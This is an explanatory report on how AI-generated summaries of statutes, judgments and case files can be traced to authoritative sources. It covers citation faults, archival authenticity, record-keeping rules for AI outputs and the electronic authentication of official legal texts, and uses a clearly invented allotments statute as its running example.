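# Keeping AI summaries of legal and official records traceable to their sources

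## What it means to trace a summary to its source

Courts, ministries and government agencies make decisions from documents such as statutes, judgments, hearing transcripts and case files that may run to thousands of pages. People who work there increasingly read summaries written by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, sometimes before reading the documents and sometimes instead of reading them. A summary has its own wording, and where it differs from the document, the document should prevail. The authoritative record is the version of a document that an institution or the law treats as decisive when versions differ. A summary is traceable if a reader can follow each statement in it to an exact passage in an identified version of the source. The overseer is the person whose job is to follow statements back to the source in this way, such as a caseworker, judge, lawyer, auditor or inspector.

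The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), counts summarising large bodies of text among the potentially useful tasks for AI in the courts of England and Wales. It adds that someone must take care that the summary is accurate, and that judges "must always read the underlying documents". What that checking involves is easiest to see on a small case. Take an invented provision about allotments, the garden plots that British councils rent out:

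> **Allotments Act 2019 (chapter 12), section 14**
> (1) A tenant may appeal against a notice to quit within 28 days of receiving it.
> (2) The council must not re-let the plot until the tribunal has decided the appeal.
> (3) Subsection (2) does not apply if the tenant owes more than six months' rent.

Suppose also that the period in subsection (1) was 14 days until Parliament lengthened it for notices received on or after 1 March 2024. A sound summary might run:

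> A tenant has 28 days to appeal against a notice to quit (s. 14(1)). The council may not let the plot to anyone else until the appeal is over, unless the tenant owes more than six months' rent (s. 14(2) and (3)).

The references in brackets are pinpoint citations, which give the exact page, paragraph or section that backs a statement.

### Quotation, paraphrase and summary

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) sorts cited text by how far it moves away from its source. A quotation repeats the source word for word. A paraphrase changes the words but keeps all the information, so the source and the paraphrase imply each other. Most summaries aim at what the paper calls entailed text, which follows from the source but may leave some of its information out. Abstractive text moves further from the source and can mix cited claims with claims that have no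 source.

A computer can check a quotation by searching the Act for the exact text between the quotation marks. The same search fails for a paraphrase, even a perfect one. For example, "While an appeal is pending, nobody else can have a tenancy of the plot from the council" shares hardly a phrase with subsection (2), so somebody has to judge whether the two mean the same. For a summary, somebody also has to judge whether what the writer left out matters to the decision at hand.

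Even a quotation that matches its source character for character can mislead. Worledge and colleagues observe that the reader of an exact quotation need only check that it is not out of context, but with a statute that check can take most of the effort. Subsection (2), quoted exactly, misleads a tenant with eight months' arrears because the next sentence removes the protection.

### How a language model writes a summary and attaches a citation

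A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. It writes a summary the same way, repeatedly adding a likely continuation of the instructions, the supplied text and the words it has already written. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns judges that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases, and that the most likely combination of words is not necessarily the most accurate answer.

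Tracing a summary to its source depends heavily on what text the model has to work with. If a user asks about section 14 without supplying a document, the model can use only what it learned in training. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare this to a closed-book exam in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of commercial legal research tools. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is more like an open-book exam. The system first searches a database for relevant passages, by keywords or by similarity of meaning. It then adds those passages to the model's input along with the question, and the model writes its answer from both. When a caseworker uploads a file and asks for a summary, the system may skip the search because it already has the text.

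A model that is given the source text may still not base its answer on it. Magesh and colleagues point out that a model may have trained on far more text about a general rule than about the special condition that displaces it, and may follow its training over the retrieved passage. For section 14, the model would then write confidently about subsection (2) and omit subsection (3). The search step can cause the same omission earlier if the system stores the Act in short pieces and retrieves only the piece containing subsection (2).

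Retrieval does not by itself yield citations either. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of research on the subject, explain that a standard RAG system needs an added mechanism before it can refer to the documents it has fetched. They describe several routes to a citation:

- The model produces a reference from its training alone.
- The system retrieves passages first, and the model marks its sentences with references to them.
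- The system searches again while the model is writing.
- The model cites parts of a document that the user supplied.
- The model finishes its answer, and the system then looks for a passage to go with each sentence.

On the page the results look alike: a sentence with a reference after it.

### The four links

Tracing a statement in a summary to the record requires a citation that leads to the right version of the right document and points to the right passage. That passage must support the statement, and an overseer must be able to check it and actually do so.

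A statute keeps its section numbers when its text changes, so a section number alone does not identify the version a summary came from. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, give the example of article 219 of the French tax code, which set the standard rate of corporate income tax at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. An inspector with a question about 2018 needs the 2018 text, not the text now in force or one passed to take effect in the future. Successive versions may differ by a single number, so a search by closeness of meaning can barely distinguish them. The allotment tenant who received a notice in January 2024 had 14 days to appeal, but even a faultless summary of today's section 14 would give that tenant the wrong deadline.

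Choosing the right passage to cite is partly a matter of size. A reference to the "Allotments Act 2019" is accurate but nearly useless if the Act has sixty sections, while a very narrow reference may point to too little text to support the statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test of whether a passage *P* supports a statement *s*: would an ordinary listener accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*"? The statement must first make sense on its own. "It may not do so until then" cannot be tested until someone replaces "it", "do so" and "then" with the council, the re-letting and the tribunal's decision. Rashkin and colleagues also interpret the statement as of a stated time, which suits law well.

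The statement "According to section 14(2), the council may not re-let the plot until the tribunal has decided the appeal" passes this test if the checker reads only section 14(2), but fails if the checker reads all of section 14, which contains an exception that the statement omits. Whether a statement counts as supported therefore depends on how much of the record the checker reads, and a system that cites the smallest possible passage will tend to pass more often.

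The fourth link is the overseer, who needs access to the record. A litigant without a lawyer may not have that access if the judgment is in a subscription database. The overseer also needs time and some legal knowledge, because checking a reference takes more than seeing that it is there. Magesh and colleagues describe the check as clicking through to the reference, reading and understanding it, assessing its authority and comparing it with the proposition.

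### Seven faults

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) drew five categories of false citation from American court filings: sources that do not exist, names that do not match their references, wrong pinpoints, misquotations and misrepresentations. Summaries of statutes and case files need two more categories, omission and use of an outdated version. The table shows the summary of section 14 with each fault introduced in turn.

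| Fault | What is wrong | The example with the fault in it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent source | The cited document does not exist. | "The council may not re-let the plot during an appeal (Allotment Appeals Act 2021, s. 3)." There is no such Act. |
| Mismatched name and reference | The name belongs to one real document and the reference to another. | "… (Allotments Act 2019, chapter 21, s. 14)." Chapter 21 of that year is an Act about harbours. |
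| Wrong pinpoint citation | The document is right, but the cited page, paragraph or section does not back the statement. | "The council may not re-let the plot during an appeal (s. 14(1))." The rule is in subsection (2). |
| Misquotation | The words between the quotation marks are not in the source. | The council "shall not re-let the plot" (s. 14(2)). The Act has "must not". |
| Misrepresentation | A real source stands behind a statement that it does not contain. | "A tenant who appeals may go on using the plot (s. 14(2))." The subsection forbids re-letting and grants no right to stay. |
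| Omission | The summary leaves out something in the source that matters to the decision. | "The council may not re-let the plot until the appeal is over (s. 14(2))", with no mention of arrears. |
| Outdated version | The statement follows a version of the text that does not apply at the relevant date, usually an earlier one. | "A tenant has 14 days to appeal (s. 14(1))", about a notice received in June 2024. |

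If every citation carries a hyperlink, an overseer can catch several kinds of error by clicking it and glancing at what opens. A non-existent source is obvious at once because nothing opens. A mismatch of name and reference is usually obvious too, because the wrong title appears at the top of the page. According to *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a glance also usually exposes a plain swap of one case for another, though it is less reliable when the substitute comes from the same legal argument and deals with related law. The overseer does have to click, because an invented case can have a working hyperlink. UNC Law Library reports in *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, have occasionally linked the citation of an invented case to the real case with the same reference.

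The overseer can tell that a version is outdated if the publisher marks it. The United Kingdom's official legislation website offers many statutes as enacted, as revised and as they stood on particular dates. Its page for *Finance Act 1989, Section 182* (2005) shows the version of 6 April 2005, with a notice that a later version has superseded it. Even the latest revised text can be out of date. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the editors aim to add amendments within three months of their coming into force, and a message at the top of the page lists known changes that they have yet to make. The overseer can learn from these warnings that a text is old or incomplete, but not which version applies to a notice to quit from January 2024.

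A glance at the cited source doesn't reveal the other faults. A wrong pinpoint citation leads to the right document and a page on the right subject, so the overseer notices the error only by looking there for the specific proposition. The overseer can find a misquotation by searching the text for the quoted words. Finding a misrepresentation requires reading and understanding the source, and Magesh and colleagues think such errors are potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. For this reason, they object to the publisher LexisNexis advertising "hallucination-free" linked citations in its research tool. The claim is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. They argue that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in answer to every query would also meet that standard.

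Hyperlinks don't directly help readers notice omissions. The summary leaves out the exception, so it has no citation for it that a reader could click on. In section 14, the exception is one line below the cited words, where a careful reader would probably see it. If the drafter had put it in a schedule eighty pages later, the overseer could open every reference in the summary, find every statement supported, and still wrongly tell a tenant with eight months' arrears that the plot was safe.

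### Support, faithfulness and correctness

When the overseer opens section 14(1) and finds the 28 days there, this confirms citation support, which means that the cited passage backs the statement attached to it. It does not show that the model took the figure from the section. The model may have produced "28 days" from its training and then attached a passage that seemed to fit. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation.

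A citation is faithful if the model drew its statement from the cited passage, rather than attaching the citation afterwards. Wallat and colleagues call a citation of document *a* for statement *s* faithful if the system retrieved *a*, *a* supports *s*, and *a* causally influenced *s*. Support is therefore necessary but not sufficient. They regard citations as unfaithful by design when a system finishes the answer first and looks for sources in a separate step. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, stress that unfaithful citations are hard to notice, because the answer can be right and the citation well formed.

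Whether the model worked from the record or from its training matters mainly for the sentences that nobody has checked. Once the overseer has confirmed that the Act says 28 days, that sentence is correct either way. But a model that works from the record will change its summary when the record changes, whereas one that works from its training may go on giving 14 days after the amendment, while citing the amended section. A developer can test for the difference by changing the model's copy of the Act, say to 35 days, and checking whether the summary changes too. The overseer cannot tell the difference from the finished summary alone, because the sentence and the reference are the same in either case.

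Terms vary between papers. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) uses "faithfulness" for what this report calls citation support. It also distinguishes support from topical similarity. For example, a passage about allotment appeals in general is on topic but may not support any specific deadline. Magesh and colleagues call an answer "grounded" only if its sources are also legally applicable, so citing law from the wrong jurisdiction fails their standard even if the model reported that law accurately.

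Correctness is also distinct from support. A true statement can have a worthless citation. Magesh and colleagues construct an example in which an answer says that the United States Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A fully supported statement can also be false. Suppose that a clerk misread the ledger and wrote a note in the council's file putting the tenant's arrears at seven months' rent, when the true figure is five. A summary that repeats the seven months and cites the note passes every test of support, and the council relies on it to re-let a plot that section 14(2) protects. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source out of their test. Archivists use the term authenticity for whether the note is what it purports to be, and reliability for whether anyone should trust it as a statement of fact.

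## What archival theory requires of a record and of a summary

The clerk's note about the seven months' arrears gives the wrong figure, but it is authentic because the clerk wrote it on the date it bears and nobody has altered it since. Archivists judge authenticity separately from truth because they look after far more documents than they could verify. They can usually establish where a document came from and what has happened to it since. Someone checking an AI summary needs to know this about both the summary and its source.

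### How archivists decide whether to trust a record

In *Why a world gone digital needs archival theory more than ever before?*, Luciana Duranti (2022) defines a record as a document that someone made or received in the course of an activity and kept for further action or reference. Duranti directs InterPARES, an international project that has studied the authenticity of digital records since 1998. According to her, records are valuable as evidence largely because they are by-products of work. For example, a clerk writes a note to administer allotments, not to persuade a tribunal that might read it years later.

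Duranti calls a record trustworthy if it is reliable, accurate and authentic. ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), the first part of the international records management standard ISO 15489, lists the qualities of an authoritative record as authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability.

- An authentic record is what it purports to be, and its purported maker or sender did make or send it at the purported time.
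- A reliable record gives a full and accurate account of the facts it attests to. It should date from the event or soon afterwards, and come from someone with direct knowledge or from a system that the organisation routinely uses to conduct the transaction.
- A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered.
- A record is useable if people can find it, retrieve it, display it and interpret it.

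The wording of the last two follows the American federal rules on electronic records, which FindLaw reproduces. Accuracy, which ISO treats as part of reliability, means that the individual facts and figures are correct. Good conditions for making a record make accuracy more likely but don't guarantee it, since a clerk with the ledger at hand can still misread it.

InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) divides authenticity into identity and integrity. A record's identity consists of the facts that distinguish it from every other record: who made it and for whom, when, in what matter, with what attachments, and how it relates to other records of the same activity. This last relationship, which archivists call the archival bond, connects the clerk's note to the notice to quit, the tenant's reply and the decision to re-let, usually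 through a file number. A slip of paper reading "seven months" would prove nothing about anybody if it were separated from that file. For integrity, InterPARES requires only that a record be complete and uncorrupted in its essential respects. An email can lose its typeface and still meet this standard, but a map that loses its colours may not.

Provenance is the documented origin and custody of a record. Archivists presumed that a paper record was authentic if its creator had relied on it in ordinary business and its custody had been unbroken since. Duranti points out that even a forged document counts as authentic in the archival sense if an office trusted it and acted on it, because it is the document on which the office acted. The same reasoning applies to a mistaken AI summary. If an official relied on the summary to decide a case, it is an authentic record of how the official reached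 the decision, and its mistakes are a reason to keep it.

Duranti (2002) argued that reliance and unbroken custody no longer justify presuming that electronic records are authentic, because such records are too easy to alter. The institution has to supply further evidence. InterPARES lists eight requirements, including controls on who may change or destroy a record, procedures against loss and corruption, and a rule identifying the authoritative copy where several exist. The presumption of authenticity grows stronger as an institution meets more of these requirements.

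### Why a digital record is always a copy

A computer may store an email's header, message, signature and attachments in separate places and assemble them into what looks like a single object each time someone opens the email. Duranti therefore distinguishes the stored record, which consists of bits in a system, from the manifested record that appears on the screen. Over the decades an archive has to convert its files to new formats, which changes the bits, but it must keep the content and form of the manifested record. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on records in the cloud, Duranti and Rogers (2019) conclude that nobody can preserve a digital record itself, only the ability to reproduce or recreate it. A digital signature protects the exact bits, so it does not survive their conversion and is of limited help over long periods.

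Recreation applies when the system does not store the record as a finished document. If the archive has preserved the data, the same database query should return the same record. A chatbot, however, can word a summary differently each time it receives the same prompt, and the supplier may withdraw the model within a year. An agency that wants to be able to show a summary again therefore has to save the text itself.

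A summary is not a copy of its source either. InterPARES recognises three kinds of copy: one identical to the original, one that imitates the original's content and form but can be told apart from it, and a simple copy that reproduces only the content. An official preserver can attest that any of these is authentic. A summary drops some of the content and rewords the rest, so an archive could certify that it holds the summary, but not that the summary is a true copy of its source.

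### Testing an AI summary of an authentic transcript

Suppose the allotment tenant's appeal reaches a tribunal on 3 June 2025. The tribunal issues an 80-page transcript, corrects it on 10 June and stores it in a system with proper controls, so its authenticity is not in doubt. On 20 June a council caseworker uploads the transcript to an AI tool, asks for a one-page summary of the arrears, and saves the result in the case file.

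A summary headed only "Tribunal hearing, 3 June 2025" purports to come from the tribunal on the day of the hearing, so it fails ISO's test of authenticity. With the heading "AI-generated summary of the corrected transcript, made for the council on 20 June 2025", it can pass. InterPARES also identifies a record by who issued it, who composed it and whose user account it came from. The council issued the summary from the caseworker's account, but no person composed the text. The InterPARES definition of a writer assumes a natural or legal person with the authority and capacity to put the content into words. Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, notes that AI systems cannot be the responsible authors of records under existing legal frameworks. ISO does allow software to count as an "agent" if it routinely performs records processes, so a records system can name the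 tool, but somebody at the council must still answer for the text.

The summary's integrity and archival bond need evidence separate from the transcript's. The tribunal's logs show that nobody has tampered with the transcript, but they do not cover the summary saved on the council's server. If the caseworker corrects two sentences of the summary and saves over the first version, nobody can later tell the model's words from the caseworker's. To document the archival bond, the council also has to link the summary to the corrected transcript and to whatever decision the summary informed.

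The transcript and the summary differ in reliability. The transcript records the hearing close to the event, while the model that produced the summary had no access to the hearing beyond the text it received. Even if the council uses the tool routinely, this does not satisfy the second half of ISO's condition, which concerns systems that conduct the transaction, as a bank's payment system both makes a payment and records it. The summarising tool conducted no part of the hearing. The summary is therefore excellent evidence of what the caseworker had on the screen on 20 June, but its value as evidence of what the tenant said depends entirely on its agreement with the transcript.

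An authentic summary of an authentic transcript can still be inaccurate. Suppose a tenant told the tribunal, "I owed seven months at Christmas, but I paid two of them in January", and the summary reads "The tenant admitted owing seven months' rent". A reader of the summary would wrongly conclude that the tenant had lost the protection of section 14(2). The transcript's authenticity does not prevent this mistake, but it means that an overseer who finds the passage can rely on it to correct the summary.

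### What paradata would have to record

Paradata is documentation of the process, tools and people that produced a record or description. *Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) traces the term to the sociologist Mick Couper, who in the late 1990s saw a use for the keystrokes and cursor movements that computerised surveys collected along with the answers. Specialists in digital heritage later adopted it for notes on how they had reconstructed a lost building, including which parts rested on evidence and which on conjecture. InterPARES has since applied the term to AI. Metadata describes a record so that people can find and display it. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two is contested, and quote Mark Mudge, who considers it a "distinction without a difference", but an overseer can ignore that dispute as long as someone keeps the information.

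For the summary of the hearing, the minimum would be something like this:

| What to record | In the example | What an overseer could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source version | Corrected transcript of 10 June 2025, all 80 pages | Whether the model worked from the uncorrected text, or from only part of it |
| Model | Name and version of the tool and of the model behind it, with its settings | Which other summaries might share a fault found in this one |
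| Prompt | "Summarise the evidence on arrears in one page", with any standing instructions | Whether the caseworker's request caused an omission |
| Time | 20 June 2025, 14:05 | Whether the caseworker read the summary before or after deciding |
| Reviewer | The caseworker's name, the pages checked and the changes made | Whether anyone compared the summary with the transcript |

Duranti stresses the relations between such items more than the items themselves. A prompt in the supplier's log, a summary in a shared folder and a decision in the case system are of little use if nothing connects them. Duranti also counts organisational documents, such as the agency's AI policy, staff training and impact assessments, as paradata.

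Paradata shows who used which tool, how, and with what effect, which is what someone needs to assign responsibility. Even if complete, it would not explain why the model left out the January payment. Duranti assigns that question to explainable AI, the study of why a tool produces a given output from given inputs.

AI legislation gives agencies only limited help in deciding what to keep. *Navigating accountability* (Cameron, Franks and colleagues, 2025) examines laws, regulations and frameworks from the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Singapore. It finds that these texts clearly describe activities that imply record-keeping, but that it can be hard to identify which documents would be sufficient evidence. In practice, that depends largely on each government's general rules about records.

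### The American memorandum of August 2026

The US National Archives addressed the question in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* dates the memorandum 21 August 2026. Under the Federal Records Act, information becomes a federal record only if an agency makes or receives it in connection with public business and preserves it, or ought to preserve it, as evidence of the agency's activities or for its informational value. The National Archives therefore concludes that using an AI platform does not in itself create a record. Whether the material becomes a record depends on whether the agency then relies on it in a decision, circulates it, uses it in official business, brings it into an agency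 system, or has to keep it for legal or business reasons.

The test gives fairly clear results for summaries at the extremes. An AI summary of a meeting is likely to be a federal record if staff circulate it or if it serves as the official record of the meeting. It probably isn't one if an employee keeps it only as a reminder. Other AI outputs are likely to be records if the agency saves them in its systems and uses them officially, but not if nobody acts on them. In one of the memorandum's examples, an employee questions an AI system for a white paper, changes topic and never uses or shares the answers. Those exchanges are likely non-records, even though the employee had switched on the tool's log. In a second example, an agency's security department extracts the log of one employee's AI use for an investigation, and the extract becomes a record.

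Intermediate cases are harder to classify. An official might read a summary in a commercial chatbot, decide a case based on it and close the window. Using the summary in a decision suggests that it is a record. Yet the National Archives also advises that an agency has not necessarily "received" material on a third party's platform unless someone downloads or otherwise captures it and uses it officially. The list of likely records includes prompts only if an agency system has captured them and their use goes beyond "personal convenience", the exception that opens Will's (2026) news report on the memorandum, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. As a safeguard, under *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009) in the Code of Federal Regulations, agencies should treat material as a record if they cannot clearly determine its status. But a records officer can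 apply that rule only to material they know about, and in this case only the official knows about the summary.

Even a summary that counts as a record may not be kept for long. Under the National Archives memorandum, some AI records will be "intermediary", meaning that they are used in creating a subsequent record, and agencies may destroy them once the subsequent record exists. On that wording, an agency could delete a summary as soon as the official had finished the decision letter based on it. The underlying rule, the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023), is much narrower. It covers only records that exist for the *sole* purpose of creating another record and that the agency does not need to meet its legal or financial duties, to make or review a decision, or to show how officials reached one. The agency must also wait until the final record exists or until it no longer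 needs the earlier one for business, whichever is later. A summary that shaped a decision looks like evidence of how officials reached it, so the schedule would not permit its early destruction. The memorandum cites the schedule but omits these conditions, so an official who reads only the memorandum could easily delete records the agency must keep.

Suppose this happens to the summary of the tenant's hearing, the council re-lets the plot, and the tenant complains. (A British council is not subject to American law, but the same reasoning applies.) An auditor can still compare the decision with the transcript and see that it ignored the January payment, so the tenant may well win. But the auditor cannot tell whether the model omitted the payment or the caseworker overlooked it, and so cannot tell whether the remedy is a different tool or better training. Nor can anyone search for other tenants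 whose summaries contained the same mistake. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies which fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively insulate their decision-making from oversight. That is true of the cause of an error, but less true of the error itself, which an auditor can still find as long as the source and the decision both survive.

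Agencies do not always keep the source of a record. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) gives the example of a meeting recording made expressly to produce detailed minutes. The recording is an intermediary record, and the agency may delete it once the minutes exist. That guidance predates the memorandum, which allows an AI summary to serve as the official meeting record. If an agency treats such a summary as its detailed minutes and deletes the recording, the summary becomes the authoritative record and there is nothing left to trace it to. The National Archives excludes interviews, interrogations and other questioning of individuals from this permission, which protects the people with most at stake, but the exclusion does not cover ordinary meetings at which officials settle policy.

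The memorandum leaves room for agencies to do better, since each agency has the main responsibility for deciding what counts as a record. The National Archives suggests that an agency might require staff who answer freedom of information requests to keep the prompts they used to search for documents, in case they later have to justify the search in a sworn declaration. An official who used a summary to find the relevant parts of a case file is in much the same position. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) goes further, arguing that the public is entitled to the prompts because they help determine what a chatbot produces.

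### Australia and New Zealand

The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* treats all AI-generated content that a federal agency creates or receives as a Commonwealth record, so the agency has to decide only how long to keep it. Agencies must keep outputs they rely on to support decisions. A summary that forms the basis of a final document may count as a major draft and need to be kept too, even if the document is routine. Agencies may destroy minor drafts and reference material, including preliminary AI transcripts of routine low-level meetings once someone has accepted the minutes.

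Australian guidance on prompts is less strict. Agencies generally need not keep them, except to show how the AI produced a particularly valuable output. If technical obstacles prevent an agency from capturing the inputs, it should at least name the sources in the metadata. If an agency's own risk assessment shows that it needs the prompts as evidence but it cannot keep them, the National Archives of Australia advises it to consider whether AI is appropriate for the task. When staff file an AI transcript without reviewing it, they should take the small step of stating in the title or notes that AI generated it and that the content is unconfirmed.

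New South Wales is stricter about documentation. According to the NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping*, any record made in the course of government business is a State record, whoever or whatever made it. Leaving AI-generated text in the AI tool is not enough, and AI-generated records need extra metadata that confirms AI generated them and identifies the software and the prompts, inputs or algorithms used.

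The New Zealand Government's *Public information and AI* gives example scenarios. A team that summarises its meetings with AI may need to keep the summary if it informs decisions or later work, along with the edits that staff accepted and a brief note of the tool. An adviser who drafts with AI may need to keep the draft if it contributed meaningfully to the final version, the prompt if it is needed to understand how the content arose, and evidence of staff review. New Zealand's guidance comes closest to covering the reviewer row in the table above. None of the American, Australian or New Zealand guidance expressly calls for recording the model version. Without it, an agency that discovers a fault cannot tell how far the fault extends.

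### The objection that people never met these standards

A sceptic could reply that this holds AI to a standard no human summary has met. Officials have always worked from colleagues' briefing notes, and few of those notes state which version of the file the writer read or which pages they skipped. Archivists' descriptions were never neutral. Duranti mentions Canadian inventories from a century ago whose language about Indigenous people and women is wholly inappropriate today. When InterPARES studied real electronic systems before publishing its requirements in 2002, it found very little consistency in how they captured the identity of records. The systems often did not capture certain attributes, such as the archival bond, at all.

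The sceptic has the facts right, but they support more documentation. Cameron and colleagues start from the same premise, that practitioners' choices shape what researchers encounter, and conclude that practitioners have to disclose those choices. An auditor can also ask the author of a briefing note what the author read and why the January payment is missing. A model asked the same question later will generate a plausible explanation, not a recollection, so the agency has to record this information when the summary is made. Software makes that easier, since a system that generates a summary already holds the prompt, the source file and the time.

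The objection does succeed against uniform rules. Agencies didn't keep drafts of routine staff meeting minutes before AI, and it is hard to see why they should keep five kinds of paradata about those minutes now. The Australian approach, in which the duty to keep evidence grows with the importance of the decision, seems right.

Archival theory establishes by definition that the summary and the transcript are two records, that the authenticity of one is not evidence that the other is accurate, and that some questions cannot be answered once an agency has deleted certain material. Experiments are needed to find out whether models omit the January payment in one summary out of ten or one out of a thousand, and whether a caseworker with the transcript open would notice. Riter, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Representation and Authenticity in AI Generated, Curated, and Mediated Archives*, describe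 the work on the evidential properties of AI-generated archives as initial and call for more of it.

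## Which text is official in law, and what standing a summary has

A caseworker checking a summary of a statute first has to choose which copy of the statute to check it against. The same section may appear on a government website, in a commercial database, in a bound volume and in the file that someone gave the AI tool, and the copies may not match. Legislatures deal with this by designating an official text for people to rely on and by deciding which version prevails in a conflict. The official text and the version that prevails can differ. Under the Montana Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2025), the Montana Code Annotated is the official version of the state's statutes. But the authoritative record is the enrolled bill, the final text on file with the secretary of state, which prevails if the code is inconsistent with it.

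### How an American state makes an online text official

Montana's statute is a local version of the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2011). State governments appoint lawyers to the commission to draft laws that every state can adopt. At the time, states were moving their laws online, and some were giving up print. A printed code exists in many identical copies, so anyone who suspects a changed page can compare two of them. An electronic file passes through several computers on its way to the reader, and a change at any of them may be undetectable.

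Section 2 of the model act defines legal material narrowly, as the state's constitution, its session laws (the laws as passed in each legislative session), its code and agency rules that have the effect of law. States may add court decisions, court rules and other categories. Montana left out agency rules. The definition covers material "whether or not in effect", which matters to anyone checking a decision about past events. If the allotment statute were a state law, the 14-day deadline that applied in January 2024 would still be legal material after the legislature had replaced it.

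Under section 4, a state that publishes a text only electronically must designate the electronic version as official. A state that also prints the text may choose whether to do so. The commission suggests that an unofficial online version tell readers, as a courtesy, how to get the official one.

Once a state has designated an electronic text as official, section 5 requires the publisher to authenticate it by giving users a way to determine that the record they received is unaltered from the one published. The act doesn't prescribe a technology. Only a state agency, officer or employee can be the official publisher, although the state may hire a company to produce the text. Authentication covers only the copy that users receive from the official publisher. If an AI research tool takes its statutes from a commercial database, the act provides no assurance that the tool's copy matches the official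 text.

Under Section 6, courts presume that an authenticated text is an accurate copy. Anyone who disputes this must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the record is not authentic. States that adopt the act extend the same presumption to one another's authenticated texts. The commission says that printed law books already receive this treatment. The act does not change the rules of evidence, so a judge may still ask for a certified copy.

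Sections 7 and 8 require the publisher to preserve the official text, on paper or electronically, and to keep it permanently and reasonably available to the public. The commission warns publishers to preserve legally significant formatting when they convert files to new formats, because indentation and numbering can determine how provisions relate to each other. The warning also applies to AI tools that reduce a statute to plain text before summarising it. If a closing phrase applies to all of paragraphs (a) to (c) but the indentation is gone, a model may apply it only to (c).

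At least 25 states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act (UELMA). *UELMA Enactments*, a table kept by the American Association of Law Libraries, lists 22 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands, and ends in 2022. Three more states have followed. Montana's act took effect on 1 October 2025. Oklahoma's became law on 29 May 2025 without the governor's signature, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2258* (2025). Justia's *Uniform Electronic Legal Materials Act* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the effective date in Arkansas.

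Adoption has usually cost little. Twelve of the 22 states in the table reported no fiscal impact, though California expected to spend $135,000 to $165,000 on setup and $40,000 to $70,000 a year after that. A state can also adopt the act before readers are able to verify anything. Nearly four weeks after Montana's act took effect, Coles (2025), in *HB 111, Uniform Electronic Material Act, Implementation Update*, told the state's Legislative Council that staff were still looking for a vendor.

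The larger gap is that the acts leave out many legal records. Only seven of the 22 states extended their versions to their appellate courts' opinions, although Michigan can add court materials by agreement with its courts. No entry in the table lists hearing transcripts or case files. For those records, an overseer depends on the issuing body's own controls, such as the tribunal's logs in the allotment case.

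### How a reader can tell that a text is unaltered

Most methods of authentication use a hash, a short value that a computer calculates from a whole file. A crude hash can be calculated by hand if each letter is given a number, from a = 1 to z = 26, and the numbers are added up. "The council must not re-let the plot" comes to 388. If somebody changes "must" to "may", the total falls to 354 and no longer matches the figure the publisher announced.

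This toy hash would be useless because "The plot must not re-let the council" also comes to 388. A real hash function takes account of the order of the characters and scrambles them thoroughly. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns a file of any length into a value usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different value, and its designers intended that finding two files with the same value would be infeasible.

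A hash doesn't prove who published the text. Someone who broke into the publisher's website could replace both the statute and the hash beside it. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of mathematically related keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key.

Suppose, again with numbers far too small for real use, that the public key is the pair 33 and 3 and the private key is 7. The publisher divides the hash, 388, by 33 and keeps the remainder, 25. It then raises 25 to the power of 7 and divides by 33 again, and the remainder, 31, is the signature. A reader raises 31 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets 25, the same remainder as the text's hash. The altered sentence has a hash of 354, which leaves a remainder of 24, so the check fails. Anyone could work out the private key in this example, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11. Real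 systems of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are far harder to factor. The reader also needs to know whose public key it is, which an independent authority confirms in an electronic certificate.

When the Uniform Law Commission finished its work, Utah was authenticating its administrative code with hash values. Delaware was using digital signatures for its administrative rules, and Arkansas was using them for its court opinions.

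### The European Union's Official Journal

The European Union (EU) moved its authoritative text online in a single step. In *Skoma-Lux* (2007), the Court of Justice held that the EU could not enforce a legal act against individuals unless it had properly published the act in the Official Journal. Putting the text on a website was not enough, because no EU rule gave online publication legal effect. *Council Regulation (EU) No 216/2013* (2013) changed that, and since 1 July 2013 only the electronic edition of the Official Journal has been authentic and had legal effect. That edition must carry an electronic signature and remain online free of charge indefinitely.

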